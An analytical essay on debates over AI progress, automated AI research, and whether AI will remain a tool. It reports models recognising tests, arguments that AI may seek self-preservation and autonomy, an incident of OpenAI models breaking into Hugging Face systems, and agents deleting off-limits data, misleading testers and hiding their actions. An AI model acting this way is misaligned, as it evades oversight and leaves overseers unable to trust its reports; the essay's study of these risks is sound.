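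Some of Anthropic's tests suggest that AI is getting better at parts of AI research. The company regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In another experiment, agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's best, while two researchers who spent about a week on the problem closed 23%. The agents designed all their own experiments, and the work cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

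Anthropic's evidence on judgment is weaker. The company picked 129 moments because a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, leaving room for improvement, and asked its models what they would have done next. In 64% of cases, another Claude model, acting as judge, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to what the researcher had done. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

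These results fit the Amdahl model best. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck and its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. It expects gains to keep compounding while people set the direction. It says recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors, could follow but isn't inevitable.

In late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than Good had in mind. If that is what Kavukcuoglu meant, his statement is consistent with any of the four models.

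### A test of original research, and two forecasts

Outside researchers have tested whether AI can do the parts of research that companies still leave to people. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers and asked the original authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Narayanan, whose team was running a similar test, said in his keynote that the advantages of this approach are that the judges have thought about the problem for months and the agents can't find the answer online.

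That fits the Amdahl model, with AI doing the engineering but falling short on ideas. Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up came on a task where people had set the goal and the measure of success in advance. But two papers are a very small sample, and someone who expects an explosion could argue that its early stages would look the same.

Forecasters disagree in much the same way. The AI Futures Project assumes something like the explosion model in its scenario. Ege Erdil's median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work fits better with a long period of Amdahl-like bottlenecks or an expanding pie. Much of this disagreement seems to be about the gap between clean, well-defined tasks and messy real work, which Wiblin (2026) lists as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

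### Why the sceptics' case depends on this debate

Few prominent sceptics now deny that AI helps to build AI. They doubt that the improvements will compound, or that compounding improvements would transform the world quickly. Narayanan makes both arguments in his keynote. He says the normal-technology framework is right "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives recursive self-improvement as the example. He and Kapoor made a similar concession in a 2025 footnote.

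The exception matters because the framework relies on history. Narayanan expects AI to change work over decades, as electricity did. But electric motors didn't design better motors, and if advances in AI began to speed up AI research, electrification would be a poor guide to what followed. Even a reader who accepts everything Narayanan says about slow adoption would need an answer to Toner's second question to know whether his framework will continue to apply.

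He also argues that recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are separate things, and that none of them guarantees another. He credits Toner, among others, with similar points. A company might announce recursive self-improvement when a model had merely proposed many small changes and kept the ones that worked, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search". The most ambitious version would require AI to replace the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He expects near-term self-improvement to make AI faster and more efficient, since those gains are easy to measure, but he sees no comparable way to test creativity. Even a superintelligence that designed a new drug would have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

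Clinical trials are a strong reason to doubt that medicine will change suddenly, but they don't limit how quickly AI could improve inside a lab. His case there depends much more on creativity. Anthropic reasonably answers that big ideas such as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Toner's own history of the field, with its many small and medium-sized improvements, supports this. If AI does advance this way, automating the routine work could speed it up a great deal, even if AI systems have no big ideas of their own.

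Narayanan also said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human invention. About two months later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. He could fairly reply that a computer can check a proof. He had also presented his views on creativity as hypotheses that needed testing.

In their 2025 conversation, Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine looking inside the AI companies and finding systems that worked at the level of team leads, made purchasing decisions and moved large sums of money. He said this would "substantially change my views". What Anthropic described in 2026 falls short of this, because people there still choose which problems to work on.

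## Will future AI systems still be tools?

Toner's third debate is about whether advanced AI will still be a tool. People might keep using it as they use other machines, or they might have to deal with systems whose behaviour depends on more than their users' intentions. Resolving the first two debates would not settle this one, because a very capable system could still be a tool and a fairly limited one could already be hard to direct.

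### The case for the tool view

Toner thinks the idea that AI is a tool is a very reasonable place to start, and that anyone who doubts it should spend some time with it first. Most technologies are tools, and so are nearly all of today's AI systems. For example, someone opens ChatGPT, types a question, gets an answer and closes the app. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and Toner suspects that many people hold this view without having spelled it out.

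She pairs them with Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. By her summary, he believes future systems will be safe because people set their objectives and guardrails, and the systems can't deviate from them. But in a WIRED interview that AIPressRoom reposted, he admitted that nobody had yet demonstrated the design he had in mind. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a Paris talk in which he contrasted such systems, safe "by design", with language models, which depend on fine-tuning. His assurance therefore doesn't cover the models that companies sell today. Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that controlling even LeCun's own design depends on solving a hard technical problem with the module that determines which outcomes the system treats as bad.

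Narayanan and Kapoor's view doesn't depend on LeCun's design working, because most of the control they describe lies outside the model. They list audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and the security rule of "least privilege", which gives a system only the access its task requires. These measures fall between two extremes they reject: trusting the AI to make its own safety decisions, and having a person approve every action, which they expect to turn into rubber-stamping.

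They also expect AI systems to earn trust gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it make any important decision.

Toner says things become a lot simpler if AI remains a tool. The important questions are then who is using it and what they want to do. Nobody has to worry much about the system's own goals, although people would still care how a chatbot answers political questions. AI could still malfunction, but in much the same way as earlier technologies.

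Whether AI remains a tool also affects policy. Narayanan and Kapoor worry mainly about people using AI for their own ends, from terrorism to business practices that increase inequality. They therefore want to prevent power from becoming concentrated, which often means making AI more widely available. Someone who expects AI to escape human control has reason to want very few people to have access to the most powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can compromise between these approaches, because a defence against one danger may make the other worse.

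### Grown, not built

Researchers often say that AI systems are grown, not built, and Toner gives this as a reason to doubt the tool view. Engineers assemble a smartphone from components and understand in detail how each one works and how they fit together. Training, by contrast, adjusts a language model's numerical parameters until the model seems to work, and developers then test it to find out how it behaves. Toner compares the model to a plant, an animal or even a bacterium.

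The claim that people set an AI system's objectives is questionable, at least for current models. Developers choose which behaviour to reward, but they don't write an objective into the model, and they can't simply look inside it afterwards to find one.

Narayanan and Kapoor count the ability to look inside a model as one of the defender's advantages, but they say its value depends on how the system is designed and how much people invest in research on it.

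People don't have to understand something to use it as a tool. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Because of how they train AI, developers can't vouch for a model by inspecting its design, as they could with a phone, but that doesn't mean the model has aims of its own.

### Situational awareness

Toner next points to situational awareness, a system's ability to take account of its own circumstances. She stresses that this has nothing to do with consciousness. Some models remark that a strange hypothetical looks like a test. If a model behaves differently because it has recognised a test, the test no longer serves its purpose. A phone doesn't change its behaviour when its makers check whether it survives in water. The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its policy work, compared this to working in a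 hammer factory where one day a hammer comes off the line and announces that it is a hammer.

The evidence has grown since Toner's talk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. Testers could therefore miss dangerous abilities before a model's release.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A car that does this is still a tool, and its makers are to blame. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software for that purpose, while an AI model can recognise tests without anyone at the company programming it to.

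Situational awareness weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about earning trust. Their paperclip robot fails early because it behaves just as badly when little is at stake. If a system can tell a trial from real use, a good record in trials is weaker evidence of how it will act later. They discuss this possibility and accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and expect better AI to help detect deception as well as carry it out.

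A model can recognise a test without having goals, because test scenarios are often contrived and its training data may well include descriptions of similar ones. This recognition shows that a test result can depend on whether the model recognises the test, a problem engineers seldom have with other machines. It doesn't show whether the model would behave worse outside the test.

### The incentive to build autonomous systems

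Toner's last reason is that companies have a strong commercial incentive to make AI both autonomous and general, so that a customer can give a system a large, complicated goal and let it pursue that goal with little review. She allows that this may turn out to be infeasible, or that people may decide against it. Otherwise, she expects companies to build such systems, and she doesn't think it will make sense to call them tools.

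Incentives are good evidence of what companies will try to sell, but weaker evidence that people will lose control of it. A system can be autonomous and still be a tool, as a thermostat is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to favour AI that people can control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth buying. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the industry. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

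They concede that the market worked much less well for social media feeds, because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. They also expect companies to be constantly tempted to let AI do bigger tasks from start to finish. Market discipline probably works best when failures are public and easy to trace to a product. When a company uses AI only internally, there are no outside customers who could stop using it.

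### What Jack Clark wrote

Toner supports her doubts by quoting Clark's newsletter. FAR.AI's transcript of her talk garbles the quotation, so that Clark appears to deny that developers are making "dumb tools or training synthetic minds". Clark (2025) actually wrote in *Import AI 404*, "We are not making dumb tools here – we are training synthetic minds".

Toner likes the passage because it doesn't depend on AI being conscious or having feelings. She concludes from it only that training systems on difficult, open-ended tasks may produce strange behaviour that you wouldn't expect from a tool. Clark went much further. He argued that solving harder problems leads a system to model the world and see itself as distinct from it. In his view, the system then begins to act in ways that reward this "self", and eventually wants to preserve itself and gain more autonomy. He thought people would one day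 need to work out a partnership with such minds.

The later steps of this argument are much weaker than the first. A satnav tracks its own position without caring what happens to itself, so a system could model itself without valuing itself. A system might still try to preserve itself because it can't finish its task once it has been switched off, but this would come from the task and not from a sense of self.

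That October, Clark (2025) made a more cautious argument, closer to Toner's reading, in *Import AI 431*. He wrote that AI systems' situational awareness frightened him because it is a symptom of something very complicated inside them that nobody can fully explain or predict. He added that his case didn't depend on whether the systems are truly self-aware.

### A market or a bureaucracy

Toner describes the opposite extreme from a tool as something like a second species. As a middle ground, she suggests thinking of AI as an optimisation process, perhaps a self-sustaining one, like a market or a bureaucracy. People don't pick up a market, use it and put it down as they would a tool, and it keeps running when one person stops paying attention. It isn't necessarily a mind, but people can still sensibly ask what it is optimising for and what it will probably do next.

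Others have also compared AI to markets and bureaucracies, but for different reasons. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) point out that markets and bureaucracies produce simplified but useful summaries of what large numbers of people know and want, such as prices and gross domestic product. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* develops the idea through the work of Herbert Simon, who studied markets, administrations and computer programs as related ways of processing information. This comparison is about how AI condenses human knowledge, while Toner's is about systems that push the world in some direction. The former is compatible with the tool view, since people consult prices and statistics all the time.

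Her middle position differs from the other two on what AI would be. On what people need to worry about, it is closer to the second-species view, because the direction of the process matters even if every user means well. AI could also keep running without any instinct for survival, because companies would maintain it to make money and other organisations would come to depend on it.

A defender of the tool view could accept much of this. Social media recommendation systems already optimise for something, and it is hard for any one company to give them up while its rivals use them. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss them as normal technology that governments have been slow to regulate. The disagreement would then be about whether people could still redirect the process. Governments can steer markets with taxes and safety rules partly because the people in those markets respond to them. If AI systems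 did most of the work with few people involved, those methods might not work.

### Whether AI is a tool and whether it should be

The phrase "can and should" in Narayanan and Kapoor's statement combines a descriptive claim, that AI is a tool and will probably remain one, with a normative claim, that people ought to keep it that way. They explicitly present their whole thesis as a description, a prediction and a prescription. Toner asks only about the technology's future, so a good argument for keeping AI under control doesn't answer her question.

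*AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025), an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, defends both claims. It responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who had said on television that AI is an agent and not a tool. Margaryan argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on itself, and that machines cannot currently do any of this. Margaryan also rejects the idea that AI can be a collaborator, because real collaboration requires partners with a comparable capacity for moral responsibility, and concludes that AI should stay firmly under human control and serve human purposes.

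Margaryan's standard for agency is demanding, and a system could fall well short of it and still cause harm that nobody intended. A market crash, for example, can cause such harm even though a market has no intentions. The word "currently" also limits the descriptive claim to the present, whereas Toner is asking about the future.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, agrees that AI should remain a tool but doesn't expect this to happen by itself. He wants developers to stop short of systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and capable, and to build the "Tool AI" he describes in the chapter *Engineering the future*. People would make the important decisions, and any autonomous part would come with a guarantee that states its probability of failure and gives a reason to believe that figure. A guarantee could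 be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down, but at present such proofs work only for fairly short programs and simple properties. He adds that a tool can still be dangerous, as a chainsaw is, but distinguishes this from the danger of a pet tiger.

Aguirre therefore shares a goal with Narayanan and Kapoor, but he would impose strict limits on development, while they think control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) takes a position closer to Aguirre's. Bengio warns that AI agents may deceive people and try to preserve themselves, and he proposes systems designed to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. These systems could also monitor the agents that other developers build. Clark also doubts that "tool" is the right description, but he speaks of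 partnership, which suggests a different ideal.

People can also reject the view of AI as merely a new tool and still like Narayanan and Kapoor's policies. In *AI is not normal technology*, a critic on the forum LessWrong calls that view "deeply wrong" but thinks their policy conclusions may be correct, because abnormal AI makes strong defences even more important.

LeCun tends to combine the two claims. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that AI will be a tool for scientists "for a long time". He compares it to a staff of research assistants who may be smarter than their supervisor, and insists that "we will still be their boss". This is partly a forecast and partly a statement of what people should insist on. The comparison is also odd for the tool view, since a boss has to think about what the staff want.

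### AI inside the companies

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test, two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A week later, Toner (2026) argued in a Fortune op-ed, *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, that the incident exposed a gap in policy. The White House had recently begun, in effect, to require safety tests before companies widely release their most advanced models. Those tests do not address models that a company uses internally before release or never releases. The public knew about the incident only because both companies chose to disclose it. No existing policy for managing the risks of frontier models would have required them to tell even the government.

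Toner wants regulators to stop treating AI companies as ordinary software vendors. Large banks, chemical plants and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens face oversight of what they do internally as well as what they sell. AI companies could start by running their pre-release tests on their best internal models at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. Later measures could include mandatory incident reports and resident examiners, officials who would work inside AI companies as they do inside major banks.

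This proposal doesn't depend on how the third debate turns out. Governments inspect chemical plants, for example, which have no goals, because an accident could hurt people outside. Narayanan and Kapoor generally prefer to regulate the use of AI over its development, but they make an exception for transparency requirements, so they could support at least part of what Toner wants.

### A malfunction, or something more?

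Toner does think the incident reflects a wider pattern. She writes that AI agents tend strongly towards reward hacking, which means finding unintended ways to meet the goals people give them. Agents have deleted data that was supposed to be off limits, renamed files to mislead testers and hidden what they had done.

Defenders of the tool view can reply that these are malfunctions, to be remedied by better engineering, with more careful scoring, tighter limits on access and closer monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed a well-known example, in which an AI agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets for points, never finishing the race, because its designers had specified the wrong objective. But Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real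 world. An agent that breaks into another company's systems is a counterexample if it was trained that way.

Developers could tell the two readings apart by teaching a model that its grader wants one thing and its users want another, then observing whether its behaviour shifts towards what the grader wants.

A narrow fault, such as a bug in one game, would be unlikely to make a model follow preferences it had just learned about. If the model consistently sided with the grader, that would suggest a general tendency to please whoever scores it. People who see AI systems as tools could still call this tendency a design flaw that better training would remove.

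Developers could test that reply by blocking one way of cheating and watching whether the system stops cheating or finds another way. They could also check whether a correction made on one kind of task still works on unfamiliar tasks, when the model has no sign that it is being tested, and in more capable successors. If corrections usually last, the cheating will look like a malfunction. If the same behaviour keeps returning in new forms, people will predict it better by asking what the system is optimising for than by looking for a fault.
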